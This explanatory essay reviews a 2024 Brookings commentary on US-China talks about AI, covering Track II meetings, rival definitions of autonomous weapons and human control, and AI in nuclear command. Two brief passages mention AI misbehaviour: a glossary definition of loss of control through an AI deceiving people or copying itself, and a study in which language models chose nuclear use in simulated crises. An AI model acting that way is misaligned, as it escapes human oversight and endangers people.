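# Ryan Hass and Colin Kahl's "Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue" (Brookings, 2024)

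## What the essay argues and the talks it was written for

*Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* is a commentary of about 1,150 words by Ryan Hass and Colin Kahl, published on 5 April 2024 by the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. It concerns the first official talks between the US and Chinese governments on artificial intelligence, which the US government then expected to begin within weeks. Hass and Kahl describe what American and Chinese experts had worked out in five years of private meetings and suggest subjects for the official talks. Hass wrote in a thread on X the same day that the purpose was to support planning for the government talks. The blog Afternoon Tea For You (2024) reproduced the thread in *X posts about the U.S.-China track II dialogue on AI*.

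Hass directs the China center at Brookings. Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense for policy, led the American side of the private meetings, which Brookings has held since October 2019 with the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Kahl described that role in a 2025 Brookings webinar, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*, where members of both teams looked back on the meetings. The essay's account of how well the meetings went therefore comes from people with a stake in them.

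Diplomats call official talks between governments Track I, and unofficial talks between experts and former officials Track II. Track II participants do not speak for their governments, so they can try out ideas without committing anyone to them, but nothing they agree on is binding. A confidence-building measure is a limited step that lowers the risk of rivals misreading each other, usually without changing either side's weapons. Examples include giving notice of a missile test and exchanging information about a military exercise.

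The essay also mentions two rules of the law of war, distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires an attacker to aim only at military targets, never at civilians. Proportionality forbids attacking even a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military gain.

### From Woodside to April 2024

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met on 15 November 2023 in Woodside, California. They restored direct contact between their armed forces and restarted cooperation against the drug trade. On AI, they agreed to little beyond talks between their governments. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), Biden and Xi agreed that their governments should use these talks to deal with the dangers of advanced AI and make the technology safer. That evening, Biden told reporters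 that experts from the two countries would get together on "risk and safety issues" (White House, *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference*, 2023).

The Chinese version gave less detail. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), a short item from the state news agency, reports the agreement to hold talks but does not mention risk or safety. That wording left room for subjects Washington did not want to discuss, including American limits on chip sales. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the result a "modest deliverable" and pointed out that the form and substance of the talks were both unclear.

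In late January 2024, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, in Bangkok, and they discussed holding the AI dialogue in the spring, according to the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024). On the evening of 1 April, a senior American official said in a briefing that the dialogue should take place "in the coming weeks" (White House, *Background Press Call on the Bilateral Relationship*, 2024). The official hoped only that each government would come to understand how the other meant to manage the risks, and could raise particular worries. Biden and Xi spoke by telephone the next day and encouraged progress on the talks, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Call with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Hass and Kahl published their paper three days after the call, and the delegations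 met in Geneva on 14 May.

### The argument

Hass and Kahl begin with private talks between American and Chinese experts. They write that these talks have shown it is possible to "narrow differences and puncture myths" about how each side uses AI in national security, and they cite shared understandings on the law of war, human oversight of weapons and human control of nuclear use. The experts kept quiet about this work partly so that the two governments could gain the confidence to discuss the same questions themselves, and the Woodside summit then gave them the chance to do so.

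The weakest step in the essay's argument is the move from what experts accepted to what governments could accept, because someone without government instructions can agree to a sentence that a ministry would refuse. Hass and Kahl claim only that the governments could agree, and a few examples are enough to support that. But at the time, only American sources had supported the most striking of those examples in print. In Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), a summary dated one day after the essay, the Chinese team wrote of nine rounds and "significant consensus" without mentioning nuclear weapons, distinction or proportionality. At the Brookings webinar, Xiao Qian, the deputy director of the Tsinghua center, was more cautious about the unofficial work, saying that governments might not be ready to discuss these matters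 directly, so think tanks should do the research beforehand. Xiao also conceded that tension between the two countries had limited what the experts achieved.

Hass and Kahl also argue that dialogue is urgent because the two countries lead the world in military AI and the technology is moving fast enough that the governments should close gaps in understanding now. They do not explain how such gaps cause harm, but Chris Meserole, who helped found the dialogue while at Brookings, did so at the webinar. If each side believes that the other doesn't know how AI fails and is skipping safeguards as a result, each has a reason to cut corners too and rush its own systems into service. The teams therefore exchanged memos early in the dialogue on how AI goes wrong. This reason for talking does not depend on goodwill, because the problem is that each side lacks information about the other.

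Hass and Kahl want the unofficial meetings (Track II) to continue alongside the official ones (Track I) so that the two can "inform one another." The experts would look for subjects where the governments could make progress, and would publish what they could. Hass and Kahl don't explain how anything would pass between the two tracks, and they don't suggest regular briefings or having officials sit in.

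Finally, Hass and Kahl argue that while Washington talks with Beijing, it should also work with its allies and partners to win support for its own vision and settle shared principles for managing risk. Meserole, by contrast, said that nuclear nonproliferation norms emerged first between two powers and then spread, and the founders of the dialogue hoped that AI norms would do the same. Pursuing both at once is prudent for Washington, but Hass and Kahl do not discuss the risk that Beijing may see little point in negotiating principles that the United States is already settling with its partners.

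Hass and Kahl propose an agenda that covers military uses of AI, AI systems that threaten critical infrastructure or help someone make and release a pathogen, and the two countries' use of deepfakes and other synthetic media in each other's politics.

### The "notable lead"

In the passage on urgency, Hass and Kahl write that the United States "maintains a notable lead over China" in AI-enabled national security capabilities, but they give no evidence for this. The claim is hard to check against the position in late 2026 because armed forces do not publish scores and nearly all the public measures cover commercial models. A model that ranks well as a chatbot may not be useful in a missile.

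By autumn 2026, the gap between American and Chinese commercial models had become small. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called it "narrow and fragile" in a September Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, but newer American models had pushed it down to ninth by mid-September. The state newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), put the performance gap at about 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, emphasized the number of developers over rank, noting that three American companies at the frontier face dozens of strong Chinese developers.

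But on 26 November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the Chinese company Z.ai had missed the planned date for its next flagship model. One cause was that OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at blocking distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Moonshot, which usually takes six months between major releases, expected to take a year or more if it lost its computing power abroad, which a US Commerce Department rule had restricted since 19 November.

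The evidence closest to what Hass and Kahl had in mind comes from *Red Lines* (2026), a Center for a New American Security report that the Chinese site Huxiu (2026) published in translation. It estimates that China is three to twelve months behind the United States and catching up quickly. The leading Chinese models of early 2026 were good enough to support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but their energy use and slow responses had kept them from wide military deployment. So the United States was still ahead in late 2026, though its lead in commercial models could shrink or grow within months. Nobody outside the two governments could say with much confidence whether its lead in military systems was "notable".

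Whether a narrower gap between American and Chinese AI makes talks more or less worthwhile depends on how much of China's ability is homegrown and how much relies on American models and smuggled chips. Some Americans conclude from the narrower gap that the country should first rebuild its lead. In July 2026 Anthropic called for tighter export controls, saying that Chinese rivals were closing in through unauthorized distillation, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. Some also worry that any restraint would let China catch up. On the forum LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that the current gap matters less than what it would become if American companies slowed down.

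That is a serious objection to a treaty that slows development, but a much less serious one to what Hass and Kahl propose, because nothing on their agenda requires either country to build weaker models. The leading country would give up little by agreeing that people must supervise certain weapons, or by agreeing on a way to ask about a suspicious video. The accidents Hass and Kahl fear become more likely as the second country's systems improve and spread through its armed forces, so a narrower gap strengthens the case for these particular talks.

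The narrower gap may still make talks harder to hold. Xiao said at the webinar that fierce technological competition had made confidence-building measures less certain, and that each new round of sanctions made dialogue more difficult. But talks returned to the agenda in 2026. In January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos for reviving the official dialogue, the newsletter aisafetychina reported. In May, the American and Chinese leaders met in Beijing and agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The narrower gap did not prevent this agreement, though the timing does not prove that the gap led to it.

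### What the essay leaves out, and the January roadmap

Hass and Kahl meant the essay to help planners, but they say little about how to arrange the talks. They do not say who should be in the delegations. This mattered because the participants the White House named for Geneva included no defense ministry from either country, although military AI was first on the essay's agenda. Hass and Kahl give no timetable beyond the expected start and do not discuss export controls. They ask what channels the governments should use when a deepfake from one country circulates in the other, but they do not propose a crisis hotline.

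The most serious omission is verification, a way for each side to check that the other keeps its word. American officials were insisting on it in other fields. Asked at Woodside whether he trusted Xi, Biden answered "trust but verify." The official who briefed reporters on 1 April said much the same about Chinese assurances on election interference. Verification is harder with AI, since an outsider watching a drone fly cannot tell whether a person or a program chose its target. Hass and Kahl recommend learning from cybersecurity and setting clear guidelines early. But Lu Chuanying, a Chinese member of the dialogue who works on cyberspace, said at the webinar that states had spent years on norms of responsible behavior in that field, had no good technical means of verifying them, and ended up accusing one another of breaking them. The omission need not matter for a first meeting, at which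 officials mainly explain their own policies, but it would matter for the "boundaries of acceptable state behavior" that Hass and Kahl hope to see later.

Hass and Kahl describe human control over the final decision to use nuclear weapons as something the experts had already agreed on, but they do not include it among the subjects they recommend to the governments. They also do not set out a program for nuclear command, control and communications (the sensors, networks, people and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use).

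*A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, which Hass wrote with Graham Webster, a Stanford scholar of Chinese technology policy, appeared on the Brookings site in January, three months before the essay. Webster and Hass name a shared understanding that only humans can make nuclear launch decisions as a "tangible early win" for the official channel. They are also more specific than the April essay on other military questions. They note that both armed forces already use AI in autopilots, targeting and intelligence analysis, so giving it up is not a realistic option. They suggest that the governments work toward common expectations of how rigorously each tests and evaluates a system before deploying it. In the April essay, Hass and Kahl call for "appropriate" human oversight and respect for international law but don't mention testing.

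The roadmap also proposes cooperation on data sharing, which the later April essay omits. Researchers on climate or disease could use data from both countries, but each government fears what the other might learn from satellite data or human genomes. Webster and Hass suggest that experts from the two sides develop standards for sharing such data, drawing on techniques that let a developer train a model without seeing the sensitive information. On synthetic media, they want the two countries' labels and watermarks to be as compatible as possible, with help from industry and international standards bodies, while the April essay only raises the question of how the governments should handle labeling. Critical infrastructure, pathogens and the limits of state information operations appear only in the April essay, and the roadmap also does not mention delegations, verification or a hotline.

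Webster and Hass are firmest about what the talks should exclude. They warn that "AI" can mean anything from self-driving cars to facial recognition, and that a channel without a narrow scope could become another place to air grievances. They say Beijing should not use the talks to contest American export controls on advanced chips, because the Biden administration would not bargain over them, and Washington should not use the talks to condemn Chinese domestic surveillance. Hass's silence on export controls in April was therefore probably deliberate. Excluding the controls has become harder to defend since then, because they now directly affect when Chinese companies can release their next models, which gives a Chinese delegation more reason to raise them.

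## How the unofficial dialogue prepared the ground

The dialogue grew out of a session on AI that Tsinghua held at its World Peace Forum in July 2019. Brookings then asked Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who chaired the Tsinghua center, whether the two countries' experts could hold a dialogue on AI and national security. Xiao gave this account at the Brookings webinar in January 2025. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, paid for the meetings, which began in October 2019. Minderoo was still supporting them at the tenth round in Bali in June 2024, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the Tenth Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

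Hass and Kahl write that the two sides met in neutral countries. That fits the later in-person meetings, but Fu and Allen (2020), who had helped lead the talks, place the first one in Beijing in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*. John Allen, a retired Marine general, was then president of Brookings. The second round took place in Munich in February 2020, and the pandemic forced the third online in October. The pace then dropped from three rounds in a year to six in the next forty months. Xiao and Zhu, in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, write that the discussions "progressed haltingly" up to 2024. The ninth round took place in Munich in February 2024, and by June 2026 Tsinghua CISS had counted 14 rounds.

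The teams agreed at the start to keep the meetings private. Meserole said at the webinar that this reduced the pressure because people could talk without an audience. The talks stayed private for fourteen months, until Fu and John Allen described them in print in December 2020, though Meserole remembered the privacy lasting a few years.

### How the meetings worked

The early memos on how AI fails dealt with each team's doubt that the other understood the dangers. Fu's 2020 essay gives an idea of the failures that worried the Chinese side. In it, a rival corrupts the data used to train a reconnaissance system, the system reports something false, and commanders move forces in response. Meserole thought the memos on failure had the most effect of any the teams exchanged. But they were written by scholars, and could not show whether the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, tests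 its weapons with such failures in mind.

Another difficulty was that experts from rival countries tend to recite their governments' positions. To avoid this, the teams used scenarios, many of them written by Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming program at Stanford's Hoover Institution. The scenarios began as simple hypotheticals about disinformation and AI-enabled weapons going off by accident. Schneider deliberately hid which country had made the mistake. If the Chinese team had read that a Chinese drone sank an American ship, its members would have felt bound to defend China. Because no country was named, everyone could discuss how to stop an accident from becoming a war.

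Even the first batch of scenarios included AI and nuclear use. Schneider had wondered whether the group was ready for that, and it was. The two teams took turns writing scenarios, so each could see from the other's choices what the other feared most.

When the teams met in person, they played war games in mixed groups, with Americans and Chinese on the same side, so players could not simply play for their own country. They dealt with a conventional war in which an AI system's mistake threatened to cause unwanted escalation. Lu, who took part, recalled that almost everyone stressed the need to keep a human in the loop, because nobody knew how events would unfold once AI was involved.

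A different unofficial dialogue, held in Thailand in May 2024, had used the same device. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) quotes an anonymous former American official on one exercise, in which a weapon from "Green-Land" or "Blue-Land" kills the other country's pilot because an algorithm went wrong. The players quickly saw that nobody would believe that explanation. The official called this an eye-opener for the Chinese participants, who had preferred to discuss broad principles. To convince others that such a death was an accident, a country needs a record of earlier testing and a credible investigation afterwards, so that group went on to draft standards for both.

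Meserole also credited dinners and side conversations, while admitting that this sounds very basic. Participants had gotten to know each other over two in-person rounds before the pandemic moved the talks to video.

### What the experts agreed on

If the methods worked, one would expect the agreements to grow over the years. They did grow, though not by much.

In 2020 John Allen wrote that both teams had affirmed that AI-enabled weapons systems should comply with customary and international law, particularly distinction and proportionality, and operate under appropriate human oversight or control, and that the talks should continue. In 2024 Hass and Kahl repeat the points on law and oversight in nearly the same words. They add the need for a glossary and, far more important, the understanding that humans must control and be responsible for the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

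Neither Fu nor John Allen mentioned nuclear decisions among the agreed points in 2020. The experts may have reached that understanding later, or reached it early and kept it private. It became the best-known result of the dialogue after Biden and Xi endorsed the same principle in November 2024.

Hass and Kahl's essay is less specific about law and oversight than what John Allen wrote in 2020. Allen wrote that both the developers and the operators of a weapon should receive training and bear responsibility for obeying the law, and he gave the technical limits of AI as a reason for human oversight. Hass and Kahl leave out both points. They may have done so to keep the essay short, but the two texts don't show that three more years of meetings made these commitments more exact.

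Fu's half of the 2020 publication also shows that "proportionality" can refer to two different rules. John Allen mentions it alongside distinction, as a rule about harm to civilians in an attack. Fu also warns against excessive harm to civilians, but Fu's discussion of international law is about the United Nations Charter and the rule that a state defending itself must match its force to the seriousness of the attack it has suffered. A missile strike on a remote radar station might harm no civilians and still be far too forceful a response to a minor border incident. Two people could therefore agree that AI-enabled weapons must respect proportionality while thinking of different limits.

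### Two glossaries

The glossary was the teams' answer to this kind of problem. Xiao said at the webinar that they were encouraged by the five recognized nuclear powers, which published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussion. Tsinghua proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, according to Tsinghua CISS's April 2024 interim report. At the Munich meeting that February, the teams discussed six, including lethality, human-machine interaction and autonomous weapons systems.

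The result was two glossaries, although Andrew Forrest, the founder of Minderoo, praised it at the webinar as a "common glossary". Brookings (2024) published the American experts' definitions on 30 August 2024, then added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. The Chinese experts published their own list, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), and followed it with two more reports. The teams did not try to merge the definitions. Hass and Kahl say they did not want the lowest common denominator, and a merged definition would probably have been a phrase vague enough for both sides to accept.

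A hypothetical weapon shows how the comparison is useful. A soldier launches a small flying munition toward an area where enemy tanks are moving. The munition circles, matches its camera images against a stored list of military vehicles, selects a tank and dives. The soldier can call it back until shortly before impact. Its software does not learn or change during use.

The American experts, quoting the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, classify this as an autonomous weapons system. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator can override, so the recall button does not change the classification.

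The Chinese experts follow a paper that China submitted to the United Nations in 2022, rather than offering a comparable one-sentence test. The paper divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones that states should prohibit and "acceptable" ones that they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has at least five features.

| Feature | What it means | The munition |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Carries enough force to kill | Has it |
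| Full autonomy | No human intervention or control during the whole mission | Lacks it, since the soldier can intervene |
| Irreversibility | Nobody can stop it after activation | Lacks it |
| Indiscriminate killing | Kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | Lacks it, if it attacks only military vehicles |
| Evolution | Learns and extends its functions beyond what people predict | Lacks it |

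The munition has one of the five features. It counts as an acceptable weapon as long as people can intervene at any time and use it lawfully.

Suppose the two governments agreed in writing that neither would deploy lethal autonomous weapons without approval from senior defense officials. An American official would assume that the munition needed approval, but a Chinese official who took "lethal autonomous weapons" to mean the weapons Beijing wants to prohibit would assume that it did not. The Chinese army could then field thousands of these munitions without that approval. Washington would call this a breach, and Beijing could sincerely deny it.

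The Chinese list has another weakness. Few commanders would want a weapon that nobody can stop and that kills regardless of target, so a country gives up very little by promising not to build one. Ryan Fedasiuk, writing in Foreign Policy (2022), called China's definition "extraordinarily narrow" and said it had led American observers to doubt that Beijing was serious about negotiating limits. He found equal suspicion on the Chinese side, where people saw the Pentagon's principles for "responsible AI" as a way around multilateral restrictions. A glossary cannot remove that suspicion, but it does let negotiators see in advance which sentences will cause trouble.

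### "Meaningful human control"

The American definition of an autonomous weapon covers more weapons than China's "unacceptable" category, but China is stricter on meaningful human control.

The American experts name three components. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to be sure the action is lawful. Third, the weapon has been properly designed and tested, and its operators have been trained to control it. None of these requires a person to approve the particular tank that is struck. A well-trained soldier who launches a well-tested munition into an area containing only enemy armor could satisfy all three at the moment of launch.

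The Chinese experts write that "meaningful human control" is "not an official military term" and comes from scholars. As they understand it, a human confirms the weapon's action at critical points such as verifying the target, aiming, and just before the strike. The munition does not meet this standard, because it selects the tank and dives without human confirmation. So China's list would allow a weapon that lacks meaningful human control by the Chinese experts' own account. They do not reconcile the two entries. Perhaps they consider a weapon acceptable if humans can recall it, and use the stricter standard only to define a term that is not binding.

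The phrase is not settled policy in Washington either. The American experts took their definition from a think-tank paper, while the Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The sentence both teams have affirmed since 2020, about "appropriate human oversight or control", can therefore be read in quite different ways. An American could consider human control over the launch decision appropriate, while a Chinese colleague could insist on human confirmation before impact.

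Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who joined the dialogue in 2023 through its working group on terms, said at the webinar that the group used this phrase to learn why the two sides define things differently, and that consensus was not its only aim. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general in the Thailand dialogue, made a similar point to DefenseScoop, saying that the two sides had been "talking past each other" about autonomous weapons until they put their definitions in print, and that even then one might say "system" where the other said "platform".

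### Limits and objections

The American glossary describes its definitions as neither official nor authoritative, and in 2020 John Allen gave a similar caution about the shared understandings. Ideas can still reach officials informally. An anonymous American participant in the Thailand dialogue told DefenseScoop that former officials visit their old colleagues and "debrief over a beer", and hope that the Chinese participants do the same. This route is plausible, and Hass and Kahl, who have both served in government, could use it too. The participant also believed that AI would not have been among the results of the Woodside summit without unofficial talks, but no document supports this opinion.

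The two teams also had unequal material to work from. Schneider said at the webinar that the United States had already published and discussed its policies on military AI, but the group was still waiting for comparable public statements from China. In their glossaries, the Americans could often quote a Pentagon directive, while the Chinese drew on the United Nations paper, a 2011 military dictionary, encyclopedias and civilian technical standards. The Chinese team pieced together its definition of "intelligent weapons" from two decades of Chinese scholarship. An American reader therefore learns less from the Chinese glossary about what the PLA would do.

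Qi Haotian, a Peking University scholar who worked on the Chinese glossary, gives China more credit in the 2026 report from Tsinghua CISS. He points to Beijing's calls for prudence and human control and its proposals at the United Nations. These are worth having, but they differ in kind from a directive that requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before fielding. The American record also has a gap. Three experts from the Center for a New American Security, writing in Breaking Defense (2025), complained that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had largely sidestepped norms for military use, which the previous administration had pursued intently.

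The teams also disagreed about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human cognitive abilities. Hass said at the webinar that the Chinese participants seemed more skeptical about when, or whether, it would arrive. Dong attributed this partly to a Chinese view that intelligence accumulates through experience, and partly to the need for Chinese startups to show a profit sooner. Lu doubted that the technology of the time would lead to AGI. Xiao added that Chinese scientists argued fiercely about AGI among themselves.

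Schneider thought the label mattered less than what leaders believe, because a government that thinks a machine is as good as a general may hand it a general's decisions. That is a sensible way around the disagreement, and the teams did get around it. At the twelfth round, in February 2025, they proposed 20 terms for AI risks and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). A year later, with more than 40 members present, they worked on the vocabulary of "loss of control", according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026). People can worry about loss of control without agreeing on when AGI will arrive. The American experts define it as a situation in which people can no longer direct or oversee an AI system, for instance because it deceives them or copies itself.

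Gregory Allen, a former director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, raised a harder objection in *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, a 2022 commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. He wrote that the Pentagon had twice asked the Chinese military to discuss AI risks while he worked there, and that both times the Chinese military refused to put the subject on the agenda. Prominent Chinese figures, including Fu, kept publicly calling for such talks, so China was earning a reputation for responsibility without its military joining them. Chinese diplomats could not make up for the military's absence, because the military belongs to the Communist Party and the foreign ministry cannot easily speak for it.

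Gregory Allen does not criticize the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue by name, and he thinks real diplomacy on military AI is worth pursuing. But if he is right, unofficial talks can help Beijing look cooperative while the people who would use the weapons do not take part.

In a July 2026 Brookings podcast, *From Geneva*, Hass put the general case against Track II to R. David Edelman, a former official and member of the American team. Edelman conceded that unofficial experts never have more access than officials, but said they can spend many hours working out ideas, which officials don't have time to do, and that governments can disown the results whenever they like. He said the talks had never depended on trust, only on a shared interest in avoiding a war that neither country intends. The anonymous former official in the Thailand dialogue assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting information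 for Beijing, and welcomed it because a report through Chinese intelligence would carry the American message faster.

These are good answers to anyone who thinks the participants are naive, but they don't address Gregory Allen's complaint, which is about who refuses to take part. The closest thing to a response is the list of people who wrote the Chinese glossary, which includes two scholars from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels. People close to the Chinese military have therefore at least helped to explain its vocabulary, although none of them could commit it to discussing its weapons with the Pentagon.

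## Choosing what the governments should discuss

The Brookings essay's agenda starts with military AI but leaves out nuclear weapons, the subject on which the two presidents later made their clearest commitment.

### Military accidents

Hass and Kahl want the governments to discuss how human oversight and respect for international law can prevent unintended escalation. They do not describe how such escalation would happen. Sisson gives a fuller account in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, which includes replies from Kahl, Xiao and Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the Tsinghua center.

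Sisson divides a crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. Suppose the software on a patrol drone mistakes a fishing boat for an attacking craft, and the drone fires. The error is the initiation, the shot is the action and the dead crew are the effect. The other government sees only the shot and the deaths. It cannot tell whether the cause was a software fault, an officer's order or a hacker, so it may respond to an attack that nobody ordered, perhaps with AI-enabled weapons that can also fail. Engineers can identify some errors, but Sisson also allows for errors inside the model that nobody can identify. Those would be the hardest to deal with diplomatically, because even the government responsible would not know what caused the accident.

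Speed makes this worse. In the 2026 Tsinghua CISS collection, Qi worries that an automated battlefield could move too fast for its commanders and turn an isolated incident into a confrontation that is hard to contain. Ships' crews who misread each other may still have time to call headquarters, but if both sides' systems detect and fire within seconds, there could be several exchanges before either capital hears of the first.

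To prevent this, the person overseeing the weapon needs enough time to question the machine's output, information from another source, and the power to stop the machine. Sun warns that in many systems nominally under human control, the person only gives formal approval. He would insist on real human control over nuclear command and the choice of targets, but would let some reconnaissance and logistics systems run without it if they are reliable and people can trace what they did. The exception for reconnaissance seems too generous. In Fu's 2020 example, the corrupted reconnaissance system never fires at anyone, but commanders still move their forces because of it.

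Neither country wants a war that starts with a software fault, but compliance is hard to check. In his reply to Sisson, Kahl describes a "double-distinguishability problem". Software with military uses, such as a hacking tool, may sit on both civilian and military networks, and even among military drones or satellites, an outsider can hardly tell which ones use AI. An inspection thorough enough to find out might expose secrets that neither side would show a rival.

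Kahl therefore looks for "no-regrets" measures that are worth taking even if nobody can verify them. The two countries could agree on categories of AI failure, notify each other of exercises involving drone swarms, and exchange the principles and documents they use to test AI systems, but not the code. Kahl also proposes requiring a human to authorize any use of weapons in peacetime encounters, such as when one country's jets intercept the other's aircraft or its ships shadow the other's ships.

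That last pledge is probably the best place to start. American and Chinese forces already meet in routine intercepts, and a single mistaken shot could cause a crisis. A country that secretly broke the pledge would gain little, because nobody is trying to win a battle during an intercept. The pledge also avoids the argument over what counts as an autonomous weapon, since it applies to every weapon.

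Sun is more cautious than Kahl. In the Tsinghua CISS collection, he advises the governments to deepen the principles they already share and not rush into substantive military talks. Recent diplomacy partly supports his caution. In February 2026, both countries declined to sign a declaration on military AI that 35 other countries signed at a summit in Spain, according to RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026). But refusing to sign a multilateral text doesn't rule out a bilateral one. China had also declined a text on AI and nuclear launches at a summit in Seoul shortly before its president accepted the same principle in Lima.

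### Human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and, according to the White House readout, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." They also stressed that military AI should be developed prudently and responsibly, without saying what this would require. According to the White House transcript, Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made the nuclear statement before, and that he saw no imminent risk of either handing control to AI. The statement is not binding. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, point out that neither country's policy depended on the other's acceptance, and that the two sides negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement.

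The statement covers a small part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), as a Cold War false alarm shows. The first step is warning. In September 1983, Soviet sensors registered sunlight reflected from clouds as five American missiles that would strike within perhaps 20 minutes, according to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*. The second step is assessment, when somebody judges whether the warning is real. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real American attack would be much larger, and did not recommend retaliation. If he had judged the attack to be real, the next step would have been advice, when commanders tell the leader what is happening and set out the options. The leader then decides, and the last step is transmission, which carries the order to the crews who launch the weapons.

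AI could be used at each of these steps. In warning, it might recognize an attack sooner and give leaders more time, or it might report an attack that is not happening, as Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes. In assessment, a model could estimate how likely it is that an attack is real, and in advice it could rank the possible responses. The Lima statement restricts none of these uses. A president might have six minutes left, a screen showing 97 percent confidence in an attack, and one recommended response. If the president gives the order, a human has made the decision and both governments have complied with the statement. The statement also doesn't cover software that only delivers a president's order, though a system that could issue the order by itself would plainly violate it.

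Nothing in the readout suggests that the two presidents wanted human control to cover the advice given before a decision to use nuclear weapons. Hass and Kahl's phrase, the "final decision", doesn't cover that advice either. An American lawyer might still argue that human control extends to some of it, because Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, defines "decision-making" to include the assessment, review and consultation that precede the use of nuclear weapons.

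The use of AI to advise on nuclear decisions deserves more attention than it gets. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites a King's College London study in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. No government proposes to give such a model the launch codes, but a staff officer might still ask one for options, which the US-China statement in Lima would permit.

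Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in NC3 is unrealistic, and that both countries should also consider AI's possible benefits there. He wants them to break nuclear systems and conflict scenarios down into steps, find the risks at each one and agree on red lines, but he does not say what the red lines should be. One could be that no AI-generated warning may reach a leader until a separate sensor and a human analyst have confirmed it. In his reply to Sisson, Kahl also proposes a pledge that neither side will use AI to interfere with the other's NC3, which would reduce the fear that somebody had tampered with a warning.

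Even good rules on AI in NC3 would not address two dangers. First, AI may make it easier to find a rival's hidden missiles and submarines. Qi argues that a country that doubts its weapons would survive a first attack may feel it has to use them before they are destroyed. Second, a conventional attack can start a nuclear war. In 1962, most of President Kennedy's advisers recommended conventional air strikes on Soviet positions in Cuba, and Brookings concludes from this that the ban should cover decisions by AI to strike nuclear-capable weapons by any means. Such a rule would be hard to apply because, as Sun notes, many missiles, bombers and satellite links serve both conventional and nuclear missions.

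Rand (2024), in *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues*, gives a reason for leaving AI in nuclear command off the agenda at first. A government might refuse to discuss it without concessions elsewhere, such as cuts to the missiles that threaten its own deterrent, and talks on both subjects would then stall. Rand prefers to begin with a technical topic, such as the use of AI to analyze satellite images for arms control. The warning mainly concerns multilateral nuclear meetings, where governments bring old disputes, and applies less to a separate channel on AI. The Lima agreement also shows that the two governments could separate at least one nuclear question from the rest. The next questions will be harder, because a government that says which parts of its warning system use AI also tells a rival how the system works.

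### Who deserves credit for Lima

Members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue have given different accounts of their role in Lima. At the Brookings webinar, Kahl said only that the principle had emerged as an area of agreement in the unofficial talks and that the presidents had then endorsed it. Forrest, whose foundation paid for the talks, went further and attributed the progress to the glossary's publication. The Brookings commentary on nuclear war states that five years of unofficial dialogue laid the groundwork for the decision.

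The US government publicly proposed keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons ten months before Hass and Kahl disclosed what the experts had agreed. Sullivan gave a speech on nuclear risk at the Arms Control Association's annual meeting on 2 June 2023, which Responsible Statecraft covered in *US ready for nuclear talks with Russia and China ‘without preconditions’* (2023). Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* quotes his proposal for "a human in the loop for command, control and deployment of nuclear weapons". By the Woodside summit, experts saw the idea as a possible key point of agreement, and China had shown signs of being receptive, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023).

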